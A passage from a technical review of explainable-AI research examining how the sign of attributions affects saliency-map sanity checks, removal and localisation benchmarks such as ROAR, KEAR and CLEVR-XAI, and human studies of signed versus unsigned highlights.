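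To check this, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digits by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The results had an average correlation of 0.424, about the same as the maps from the trained and randomised networks. So the remaining similarity came from the image, and on this measure the randomised network's map was no closer to the original than random numbers would be.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) later concluded similarly, in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, so the maps look alike whatever the network's weights. They also found that conclusions from randomisation tests on images do not transfer directly to text.

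When the signs were kept, the correlation on MNIST fell to 0.0, even with the black pixels included. A signed ranking places zeros between the negative and positive values. A pixel ranked near the top of one map is then as likely to rank near the bottom of the other as near the top, so the agreements and disagreements cancel out.

For example, suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black. The attributions for the other two are +3 and −1 in a trained network, and −3 and +1 in a randomised one. The correlation of the absolute values is 1, because the two maps are identical without their signs. The signed correlation is −1, because the pixel that supported the class now opposes it, and vice versa.

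Sundararajan and Taly limited their reply to integrated gradients on MNIST. They said they had not shown that explanation methods are trustworthy, only that the workshop paper did not seem to show that the methods are untrustworthy.

### Would a viewer notice?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the workshop paper that October and reported correlations both with and without signs. It confirmed that randomising the weights scrambles the signs. In Inception v3, the signed correlation for integrated gradients and gradient times input fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the absolute correlation stayed high through much of the randomisation.

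Both sides therefore agree about the numbers but disagree about what a person would see. In Adebayo and colleagues' ImageNet example, the outline of a bird is still recognisable in the maps after they randomised several blocks of layers. They conclude that looking at a map is a poor way to judge whether it depends on the model.

A second test by Adebayo and colleagues supports their concern. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. The signs in their integrated-gradients maps differed from those of a properly trained network, but the shape of each digit was still clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

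Sundararajan and Taly blame the way the maps were displayed. They drew positive and negative attributions separately and found that parts of the digit 8 changed from positive to negative as they randomised the network. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the maps from randomised networks looked disjointed. They agree that more work is needed on how viewers interpret these differences.

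Some of the evidence suggests that colour alone would not be enough. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the ImageNet maps using the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of two images by their averages, variances and covariance. Integrated gradients still showed considerable similarity, even though they calculated the index without taking absolute values. But two blank patches count as a perfect match, so areas with almost no attribution can raise the result, much as black pixels raised the rank correlation on MNIST.

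The change of sign in the 8 is obvious when the trained and randomised maps are side by side, but it is probably harder to notice in a single map, which is all that someone using an explanation normally sees. With a signed map, this person could at least notice that a stroke mixes supporting and opposing pixels, but an absolute map hides the difference between them.

Completeness offers a simpler check that does not depend on a viewer's eye. As Sundararajan and Taly randomised their network, the score for the original class fell and the sum of the attributions approached zero. They scaled each map to its own minimum and maximum, which hid this change, but they printed the sum below each map. A viewer who saw only one map could tell from a sum near zero that the evidence shown does not add up to support for the class, which a sum of absolute values would hide.

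### Why sizes survive when signs do not

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that we should expect some similarity between the maps in this test, especially with absolute values. Randomising a network from the top leaves its lower layers intact at first. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, later layers cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random. An accurate explanation should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

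The lower layers also affect which areas look important. Suppose one area of an image produces an activation of 10 and another an activation of 1, and each is multiplied by its own random weight with an average of zero. The first area's contribution will be larger in absolute value about 94% of the time. Each contribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, but a map of absolute values will usually still rank the first area higher. Binder and colleagues prove a more general result for groups of activations in a ReLU network.

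They demonstrated the effect by explaining VGG-16 before and after randomising its upper layers. The maps still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, with positive or negative values, and still left grass and water unmarked. In this test, an absolute map mainly shows where the unchanged lower layers detect features, while the signs depend much more on how the upper layers use those features.

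For this reason, Binder and colleagues recommend comparing signed attributions. They say the original tests used unsigned ones, which is true of the workshop paper, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reported both.

Even signed maps need not change completely when a layer is randomised. Some networks have shortcuts that carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer removes only part of the calculation. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has such shortcuts, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with their original values. The maps also hardly changed, which is the correct result because the network was still doing much the same calculation.

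A signed correlation of zero does not prove that the original signs were right, either. Binder and colleagues show that maps made of random noise do extremely well in these tests, because noise from one network is unrelated to noise from another. Raw gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which may be one reason they pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes reducing the influence of noise by sampling. Even a fairer comparison, though, would test only whether the signs depend on the weights.

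## How does the treatment of sign change the ranking of explanation methods?

Researchers compare explanation methods with two main kinds of test. Removal tests delete features in order of their attributions and record how the classifier's score or accuracy changes. Localisation tests check whether the attributions fall on a region people have marked as relevant. Both kinds of test need a rule for handling negative attributions, and changing that rule can move a method from last place to first.

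### The order of removal

The film review shows how much the order matters. The table gives the logit for "favourable" after each deletion, using the same exact contributions every time:

| Order of removal | Full review | 1 word gone | 2 words gone | 3 words gone | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value first | 0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Lowest value first | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
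| Largest magnitude first | 0.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Deletion tests usually rate a method higher if the classifier's score falls quickly. Ranking by signed value removes the praise first and leaves "dull" until the end, so the score falls. Ranking by magnitude removes "dull" at once, so the score rises. The signed attributions would therefore do better on this test than the absolute ones, although their magnitudes are identical and correct. Ranking by magnitude makes more sense if the test counts score changes in either direction.

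Ancona and colleagues blackened pixels in an image of a handwritten digit one at a time, starting with the most positive attributions in one test and the most negative in another. Removing the most negative pixels first raised the score, which suggests that those pixels counted against the class. Which method did better also depended on how many pixels they removed. Occlusion found the pixels with the largest effect at first, but integrated gradients did better after about 20 pixels.

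The Sensitivity-n test does not require choosing an order in which to remove features. It removes random groups of n features and measures the correlation between the sum of each group's attributions and the resulting fall in the classifier's score. For single words in the film review, this correlation is 1 with the signed contributions and −0.41 with their absolute values.

### Retraining and secondary evidence

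A classifier may lose confidence just because an image full of blanked-out pixels looks unlike its training data. To rule this out, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in 2019. ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, including the training images, and trains a new network on what remains. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

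Cai and colleagues blame much of this result on negative attributions. Highest-first removal leaves strongly negative features in place, and these often carry a lot of information about the class. They call a group of features S₂ secondary evidence for class y if it is less informative about y than the primary evidence S₁, but more informative about some other class y*:

I(S₁; y) > I(S₂; y) ≫ 0 and I(S₂; y*) > I(S₂; y)

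I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the class. According to their theorem, removal makes S₂ more informative about y than it was before.

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs each of cats, lynxes and cars, with pointed ears visible on 90 of the cats and all of the lynxes. As in the earlier example, the ears raise the probability of "lynx" and lower that of "cat", so highest-first removal deletes them from the lynx photographs but leaves them on the cats. Cats make up 47% of the photographs with visible ears before removal and 100% afterwards, which raises the information that ears carry about "cat" from 0.13 to 0.72 bits. A retrained network can use this information, so its accuracy stays high even if every attribution was correct.

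The theorem is stated too generally, because its proof uses an approximation that holds only if removal affects few images. If only one cat had visible ears, the ears would carry 0.23 bits of information before removal, mainly by ruling out cats, and less than 0.01 bits afterwards. The argument works best for features that are common in both classes.

### Removing the top features or keeping them

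Ranking features by the magnitude of their attributions is the direct remedy, since it removes strong features of either sign. Cai and colleagues call this variant |ROAR|. It can still underrate a good explanation if the data contain redundant features. When a network relies on one of two equivalent features, the explanation may assign almost no attribution to the other, which then stays in the data for the retrained network to use instead.

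Their preferred alternative, keep-and-retrain (KEAR), removes the lowest values first and keeps the top-ranked features, so higher accuracy is better. They tested both approaches on three image collections, each with its own network: MNIST digits with a small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 with WideResNet and STL-10 with EfficientNet-B0. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in per cent with 90% of the pixels removed, averaged over five runs:

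| Images | Top-ranked pixels | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Removed (ROAR) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Kept (KEAR) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Removed (ROAR) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Kept (KEAR) | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 | Removed (ROAR) | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10 | Kept (KEAR) | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

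Under ROAR, every method does worse than random removal, and integrated gradients rank last of the three on MNIST. Under KEAR, integrated gradients rank first on all three datasets, although their lead on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs.

In an illustrated example, also with 90% removed, Cai and colleagues report that keeping the top features of integrated gradients gave more than 20% higher accuracy than removing them. Removing the features with the largest magnitudes (|ROAR|) gave an accuracy 6% below random removal, as expected if the negative features had been leaking information. However, the 20% figure is larger than any gap in their tables, where integrated gradients gain 2 to 11 points, and the tables contain no results for |ROAR|.

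The MNIST scores also depend on the black background, because integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns those pixels zero attribution and blackening them changes nothing. Only about 160 of an image's 784 pixels contain ink. Removing 90% of pixels at random leaves about 16 ink pixels, but removing the pixels with the highest attributions first can leave up to 78, so high accuracy is unsurprising even if the signs are wrong. In a related test that removed the largest magnitudes, accuracy fell to 11.35%, exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set. The network had probably received blank images and classified them all as 1, the most common digit.

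KEAR can leak information too. In the example above, it would keep the ears on the lynxes and delete them from the cats, so visible ears would always mean "lynx". This raises accuracy, as the leak in ROAR does, but in KEAR higher accuracy counts as a success. Cai and colleagues take the high rank of integrated gradients as a sign that KEAR works, because theory predicts it, but this is weak support because KEAR is meant to check such predictions.

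Comparing the two tests is more informative. Cai and colleagues suggest that if a method's signs are right, keeping the top features should give higher accuracy than removing them. Integrated gradients meet this condition on all three datasets, but the gradient and SmoothGrad meet it only on MNIST. This fits the example of the light and dark balls, in which the sign of a pixel's sensitivity did not show whether the pixel supported the class.

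Sign may also explain why ROAR once seemed better at telling methods apart. Hooker and colleagues found that keeping the top features hardly distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the original comparison mixed signed attributions with squared and variance-based ones, which are never negative. For the non-negative attributions, removing the highest values first is the same as removing the largest magnitudes first. Some of the differences between methods under ROAR therefore came from the order in which features were removed.

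### Fine-tuning, and a failure on the Swin transformer

Retraining a large network for every method is expensive, so Cai and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the original one. Their cheapest version, KAFT-C, keeps the top features and updates only the final layer, using 10% of the training images. They estimate that it can be 100 times faster than KEAR. A companion test, |RAFT-C|, removes the largest magnitudes instead. They applied both to ImageNet with ResNet-50 and with the Swin transformer, whose original accuracies were 76.1% and 81.5%. With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies in per cent were:

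| Method | ResNet-50, top kept | ResNet-50, largest removed | Swin, top kept | Swin, largest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradient | 13.1 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 13.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 18.1 | 7.6 | 27.3 | 3.1 |
| Gradient times input | 15.6 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.7 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

Integrated gradients did well on ResNet-50 but were barely better than random on Swin, where they often gave high attributions to uninformative regions. Cai and colleagues offer two explanations. The score may stay flat along most of the path from the baseline, so that nearly all the gradients come from the flat part. Gradient times input, which uses a single gradient, gave similar results, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, opposing effects may cancel along the straight path, as they do for (x₁ − x₂)². Adding noise to the points on the path,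 which in effect averages over many paths, raised accuracy from 9.9% to 42.9% when the top features were kept. Noise could help in either case, so this result does not settle which explanation is right. A third cause could be negative attributions from layer normalisation, which Mehri and colleagues found in other transformers.

The ranking also depends on the share of pixels removed. When Cai and colleagues removed only the lowest 10% of SmoothGrad's values on Swin, accuracy fell to 60.1%, compared with 72.3% for random removal, so the most negative pixels were more useful than average. SmoothGrad would rank below random in a study that stopped at 10%, but far above it in one that went to 90%.

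### Scoring the location of attributions

Localisation tests leave the image and the network unchanged, but they require knowing where the relevant evidence is. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) solved this with artificial scenes of three to ten geometric objects on a plain surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the explanation should highlight the sphere. The benchmark, published in a journal in 2022 as *CLEVR-XAI*, has roughly 40,000 questions about single objects and 100,000 that are more complex.

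Arras and colleagues used two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that lies on the target object. If the object contains K pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-valued pixels that lie on it. Mass accuracy makes sense only if no value is negative, because otherwise one part of the image could hold more than 100% of the total. They therefore pooled each pixel's colour channels into one non-negative number. They tried ten pooling rules and reported each method's result under the rule that suited it best.

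The best rule for combining channel values depended on the score. For mass accuracy, summing the squares of the values worked best, in some cases after setting negative values to zero. For rank accuracy, taking the largest absolute value worked best for every method.

Squaring can increase the object's share of the total attribution without changing the order of the pixels. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels with a value of 3 each, and the background has 900 pixels with a value of 1 each. The object has 25% of the mass before squaring and 50% afterwards. Unless negative values are discarded first, the score after squaring would be the same if every pixel on the object had a value of −3.

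On the questions about single objects, the results were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The top-ranked version of relevance propagation used the z-plus rule, which ignores opposing inputs, in every hidden layer. The epsilon rule, which keeps both signs, did very poorly when used throughout the network. As in the ImageNet test of Grad-CAM, a method could do well without separating the classes, because the evidence for both "metal" and "rubber" lies on the sphere.

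Arras and colleagues note that their results contradict those of ROAR, in which integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. They suspect that retraining takes the test too far from the original network and its task. The account of Cai and colleagues suggests that the treatment of sign also contributes to the difference. ROAR kept the signs of these methods' attributions and so left negative features in the images, whereas the CLEVR-XAI scores can ignore the signs or discard negative values.

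### A score for both signs

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, propose a localisation score that uses signs. Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP) is the average of two fractions:

DPP = ½ × (positive mass inside the region / all positive mass) + ½ × (negative mass outside the region / all negative mass)

They tested five methods on 11 networks, using chest X-rays of COVID-19 and of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and photographs of pets. Their main finding was that larger networks did not reliably give better explanations. The largest network in a family came first in only 11 of 90 comparisons. The table gives the range of DPP across the networks:

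| Method | COVID-19 | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.495–0.500 | 0.496–0.500 | 0.499–0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.495–0.503 | 0.499–0.504 | 0.500–0.502 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.495–0.502 | 0.499–0.503 | 0.500–0.502 |
| Feature permutation | 0.478–0.614 | 0.453–0.509 | 0.494–0.502 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097–0.149 | 0.155–0.225 | 0.007–0.010 |

Cedro and Chlebus treat 0.5 as the score of a random signed map and acknowledge that DPP hardly separates the three gradient-based methods. But a map that locates the object well can also score 0.5. If 95% of both its positive and its negative mass is on the object, the score is the average of 0.95 (positive mass on the object) and 0.05 (negative mass off it), which is 0.5. Pixel-level maps often have positive and negative values side by side along the edges of an object, so they can score about 0.5 however well they locate the object.

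Grad-CAM scores much lower because it has no negative values, which makes its second fraction zero and limits its score to 0.5. On the pet photographs, it beat integrated gradients on rank accuracy for nine of the 11 networks but had a far lower DPP for all 11. Cedro and Chlebus compare positive-only maps with a baseline of 0, but a uniform positive map scores half the fraction of the image that the region covers. Most of Grad-CAM's apparent success disappears when it is compared with this uniform map, which scores about 0.09 for COVID-19, 0.15 for pets and 0.007 for pneumothorax.

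DPP also ignores the relative size of the positive and negative masses. If all the positive mass lies inside the region and there is no negative mass, the score is 0.5. Adding one very faint negative pixel to the background raises the score to almost 1.

A deeper problem is that evidence against a class can lie inside the marked region, contrary to the assumption that it belongs outside. When a network mistook an ox for a hartebeest, the ox's horns counted against "ox". The background can also support a class. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that label an empty green hillside "herd of sheep" or fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

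Suppose the true contributions to "ox" are +4 from the animal's face, −3 from its horns, +2 from the grass and −1 from a fence, and the marked region covers the whole animal. A correct explanation has 4/6 of its positive mass inside the region and 1/4 of its negative mass outside, for a DPP of 0.46. A faulty method that gave the horns +3 would score 0.89. DPP therefore measures whether a network and its explanation together match what people expect. A low score could mean that the explanation is wrong, that the network relies on the background, or that the object contains real evidence against the class.

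### What a published score needs to state

Removal scores from two papers can be compared only if both papers state which classifier score they explained, whether they ranked features by signed value or by magnitude, and whether they removed the top or the bottom of the ranking first. Both also need to report the share of features removed, the values that replaced them, and whether the classifier was retrained.

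Papers that report a localisation score need to state the pooling rule. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) warns that rules based on the largest absolute value or the Euclidean norm discard the sign and might change what an explanation means. Reporting scores under more than one rule helps, as *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) did on CLEVR-XAI. Papers should also give the score an uninformative map would get, which depends on the size of the region and on whether the method can produce negative values.

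A method's name does not show whether signed or absolute attributions were scored. Cedro and Chlebus describe their saliency maps as showing the magnitude of the gradient, but they must have scored signed gradients. Without negative values, a map could reach a DPP of 0.5 on the pneumothorax images only if all its attribution lay in a region that covers 1.4% of the image on average.

Methods that produce only positive values need separate treatment. In *IECLA*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2026) treat them separately in a benchmark for predicting how much each object in a photograph contributes to the emotion a classifier detects. They blur each object, measure how the classifier's score changes, and subtract the average effect of blurring comparable areas. The resulting reference values can be negative anywhere in the picture, so they don't depend on an assumption about where opposing evidence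 lies.

Guo and colleagues report two rank correlations, one that ignores signs and one that includes them. They leave the second blank for methods that cannot produce negative values. Their own method scored 0.59 without signs and 0.51 with them. A predictor built on the image model CLIP scored 0.353 and 0.172, and one built on DINOv3 scored 0.358 and 0.169. DINOv3 therefore ranks above CLIP when signs are ignored and below it when they are included, though both differences are tiny.

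## How do people read signed, unsigned and one-sided explanations?

The scores in the previous section don't measure how well people read the maps. A correct signed map is of little use if people misread it, and an unsigned one may be good enough if they can work out the directions themselves. The most direct experiment favours signed maps, but it doesn't show whether they help people understand a classifier or only help them copy it.

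### Signed and unsigned highlights on hotel reviews

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers wrote the other half about stays they had imagined. People are bad at this task, but a linear classifier that gives each word a weight got 86.3% of the test reviews right.

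The main experiment had 480 participants, 80 in each of six groups. All of them first went through a tutorial with written guidelines and ten example reviews, and then judged 20 new reviews each. The groups differed in the help they had while judging:

| Help | Result |
|---|---|
| None | About 60% correct |
| Unsigned highlights | No significant difference from no help (p = 0.67) |
| Signed highlights | About 70% correct, better than unsigned highlights (p < 0.001) |
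| Signed highlights and the classifier's answer | No significant gain over signed highlights alone |
| The same, plus the guidelines | No significant gain over signed highlights alone |
| The same, plus a statement that the classifier is about 86% accurate | Highest accuracy, but no significant gain over signed highlights alone |

Both kinds of highlight marked the ten words with the largest weights in the review, with darker shades for larger weights. Unsigned highlights were blue. Signed highlights were green for words the classifier associates with genuine reviews and red for words it associates with deceptive reviews.

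The comparison was slightly uneven because the tutorial examples had green and red highlights. People in the signed group saw colours they already knew, while those in the unsigned group had to remember which words had been red. A tutorial with blue highlights might have prepared the unsigned group better for the test or taught them even less about direction.

Another 480 people took part in an experiment comparing three sources of highlights, each with and without a tutorial. One source was the linear classifier. The other two explained BERT, a language model that classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly. LIME gave words signed weights. BERT's attention values, which measure how much one part of the network draws on each word, are never negative, so their highlights were unsigned. People did best with the linear classifier's highlights, then LIME's, then those based on attention, and all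 the differences were significant.

Lai and colleagues take LIME's lead over attention as further evidence that signs help. But the two methods also choose different words, so the comparison can't separate the effect of signs from the effect of word choice. The linear classifier's highlights and LIME's were both signed but also produced different results, so something other than sign matters.

An earlier study of the same reviews, Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), used only unsigned highlights. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Highlights alone raised accuracy slightly but significantly. Lai and Tan suspect that the gain depended on three training examples that everyone saw first. One participant had noticed that the deceptive example was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the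 same pattern elsewhere. This person could see from the highlights where to look, but had learned from the example that those words were a sign of deception.

### Understanding the classifier or copying it

Lai and Tan left out the signs to avoid revealing the classifier's answer. A year later, Lai and colleagues described signed highlights as help that avoids the influence of that answer. The earlier concern seems justified, because with two classes the balance of red and green nearly reveals the answer. One review in their paper has seven red words and three green ones, and the classifier labels it deceptive. A reader could get the same answer by counting colours, without knowing why "ask", "will" or "Chicago" should point to a fake review.

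Copying could account for the whole improvement. Suppose people agree with the classifier on a fraction t of the reviews, whether or not it is right. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong answer gives the right one, so their accuracy is

t × 0.863 + (1 − t) × 0.137

If signed highlights made people agree with the classifier on 78% of the reviews (t = 0.78) instead of 64% (t = 0.64), their accuracy would rise from 60% to 70% even if they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

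The earlier study makes this explanation plausible. When Lai and Tan showed people the classifier's answer with unsigned highlights, people followed it on 78.7% of the reviews. The classifier was 87% accurate, so the same calculation predicts that people would be 71.2% accurate. They were 72.5% accurate, so they had little, if any, ability to tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Highlighting random words also made people significantly more likely to follow the answer than showing no highlights. They followed it on 73.4% of the reviews, so some of the influence of highlights doesn't depend on which words are highlighted.

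Several results from the later study fit the same account. Adding the classifier's answer to signed highlights did not significantly improve performance, as expected if the colours had already revealed it. People who took a tutorial and then judged reviews without highlights were only about 60% accurate, and just two of the five tutorials did significantly better than no training. Lai and colleagues also interviewed 16 engineering students, 12 of whom had studied examples with coloured words. Seven of the 12 relied on memorised words or patterns, and all 12 were confused about why the words pointed to one class or the other.

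Of the 320 people who had signed highlights, with or without further help, 8.1% got more of their 20 reviews right than the classifier did. This seems to count against copying, because someone who always copied the classifier could only tie with it. But a person who is right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, would beat it on 20 reviews about 7% of the time by luck.

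The second finding is harder to dismiss. BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier, so people who copied BERT should have done better, but they did worse with its highlights than with the linear classifier's. LIME's ten words may have indicated BERT's answer less reliably than the linear classifier's words indicated its own.

A better test would record how often people with signed highlights agreed with the classifier when it was right and when it was wrong. Another would use reviews of hotels in a different city. Lai and colleagues explain that "Chicago" is a sign of deception because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. In a review of a New York hotel, however, the writer could be using "Chicago" to make a specific comparison. A reader who understood the pattern would ignore the red highlight there, while one who counted colours would still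 treat it as a sign of deception.

### Highlights for one side or both

Signed highlights can reveal the classifier's answer, but that doesn't help people who can already see it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested highlights with such people, using a model about as accurate as its users. Groups of about 100 people judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The model was right on 84% of the reviews, and everyone who had its help saw its answer and its confidence.

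Some groups also saw words that LIME had highlighted, either for the predicted class only or for both classes in different colours. Because there were only two classes, this amounts to comparing a positive-only map with a signed one.

People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays for beer (p = 0.40) or books (p = 0.42), and neither display was significantly better than showing the model's confidence alone. The same was true of a third task, law school admission questions, in which written arguments for one or two answers replaced the highlights. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence alone and 88% with the positive-only highlights.

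These averages combine gains and losses. For beer reviews, positive-only highlights raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. In a pilot study, highlighting both sides reduced this effect, presumably because people were more likely to consider the alternative. In the main study, people who saw both sides also agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low. For book reviews, however, positive-only highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong.

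A positive-only map can also change how much of a text people read. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, about three in ten said they used the highlights to read the reviews faster. Bansal and colleagues describe a book review that starts with praise and ends with criticism, which the model wrongly labelled positive. With only the praise highlighted, a hurried reader could easily stop before the criticism.

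Bansal and colleagues tried a mixed display, which highlighted both sides only when the model's confidence was below its median. People followed the model less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. One reason is that doubt helps only if people direct it at the model's wrong answers. The model was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so someone who doubted all 25 equally would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

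### Evidence for every class

When a classifier has more than two classes, showing positive and negative attributions for only the predicted class leaves out evidence about the other classes. Decision aids could instead follow a proposal by Tim Miller, a computer scientist, and give evidence for and against each hypothesis a person is considering, without necessarily recommending one. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 302 people, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high.

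The evidence came from six features, such as the house's age and location. For each feature, people saw the log ratio introduced in the first section, which is the feature's weight of evidence for a price class. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for the predicted class. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they did not know which class it concerned. The third saw the evidence for all three classes but no prediction. Each person judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them.

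| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, class not named | Evidence for all three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Chose the model's answer when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |

People who saw evidence for all three classes had significantly better Brier scores than either other group. The score is better when people are confident in their right answers and unsure of their wrong ones. They were also the best at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They chose its answer about 22 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points in the first group and 5 in the second. The three groups took about the same time.

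All the groups saw both signs, so the experiment doesn't test whether signs help. But the second group's poor result shows that a sign is of little use to readers who don't know what it supports or opposes. Many in that group ignored the evidence and relied on the features of the house instead.

In a follow-up, 95 people explained their choices in writing, and some weighed the positive evidence against the negative. For a house whose evidence for "medium" was mostly weak, one person noticed "stronger indicators in low, going both ways", meaning that large amounts of positive and negative evidence cancelled out. The strong negative evidence from the age of the house then tipped this person's choice towards "medium".

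Showing every class did not prevent mistakes when the model was wrong about all of them. For one house, the explanation showed every feature supporting "medium" and strong evidence against "high". Everyone chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". The third display may also have looked more effective than it would with a more accurate model, because the model was wrong half the time and caution was therefore useful more often.

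Le and colleagues tested members of the public and note that experts might respond differently. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same approach to photographs of skin, giving positive and negative evidence for each possible diagnosis. A similar experiment with doctors should therefore be feasible.

Explaining more classes also gives people more numbers to read. In the user study *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), LIME's explanations showed that a feature lowered the probability of the predicted class, but not which other class it made more likely. SHAP's plots included this information, but eight participants found them very confusing, with too many bars and numbers, and said that changes of scale between plots had misled them. These eight scored relatively well on one of the tasks, so the confusion was not limited to people who failed to understand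 the plots.

### When a word's meaning competes with its colour

Readers bring their own opinions about which words matter. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short reviews each, with words highlighted in random shades of red. People rated from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to the model. The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but people also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words than to fairly neutral ones with the same shade.

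Schuff and colleagues think that people partly answered the easier question of what mattered to them instead of what mattered to the model. If "but" and "superb" had the same shade in an absolute map of the film review, readers would probably rate "superb" as more important. The effect of sentiment is less certain than that of word length. It was not significant in a follow-up that used integrated gradients instead of random values, while the effect of word length appeared in both English studies and a German one. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed the effect of word length, among other effects, with SHAP values on longer texts.

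The study did not ask people which way they thought a word had pushed the decision. With unsigned highlights, they would presumably guess from the word's meaning, which would be right for "dull" but not always. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines words whose effect on a classifier contradicts what readers expect. A signed map would give the correct direction for "problems", but a reader might take it for a mistake. Signs are most informative for such words, but may also need an explanation there. The paper presents ways to detect these words and explain their effects, and a study with 300 people found that these methods worked.

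### Reading a negative value as unimportant

A signed map, unlike a positive-only one, distinguishes words that count against the class from words that have no effect. But people might still read "negative" as "less than nothing" and ignore the negative words. None of the experiments described here tested for this mistake directly, and the comments in the house price study come from people who used negative evidence correctly.

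The evidence about faint colours is better. Some participants in the study by Schuff and colleagues treated very pale words as if they had no highlight. One gave a pale surname the lowest rating and wrote that the model probably hadn't noticed it. In a signed map, a weak negative value is also pale, so people may treat it as zero. The same would apply to a weak positive value, because the paleness comes from the value's size.

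### Reading "positive" as "good"

A positive attribution to "loan refused" is bad news for the applicant. If people expect plus signs to mean good news, the explanation should be easier to follow when it is given for "loan approved" instead, with all the signs reversed.

Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) tested this idea and found that people understood explanations better when the contributions referred to the outcome they regarded as good. Adding a label in words, such as "this feature leads to +5% eligibility", removed this difference. The finding fits a tendency to mistake "positive" for "good", but does not show how often people do so. Labels that name the outcome are a simple remedy, since they work whichever class the software explains.

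### Reading an attribution as advice

A rejected applicant who sees a negative value for income will probably conclude that a higher income would help, although the sign of a contribution does not guarantee this, as an earlier section explained. Software that turns attributions into sentences can state the same unsupported conclusion. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) includes an invented conversation in which a chatbot explains a refused loan from SHAP values. The chatbot tells the applicant that an income of around $50,000 might bring that feature's contribution to zero or above, but nothing in the SHAP values supports that figure.

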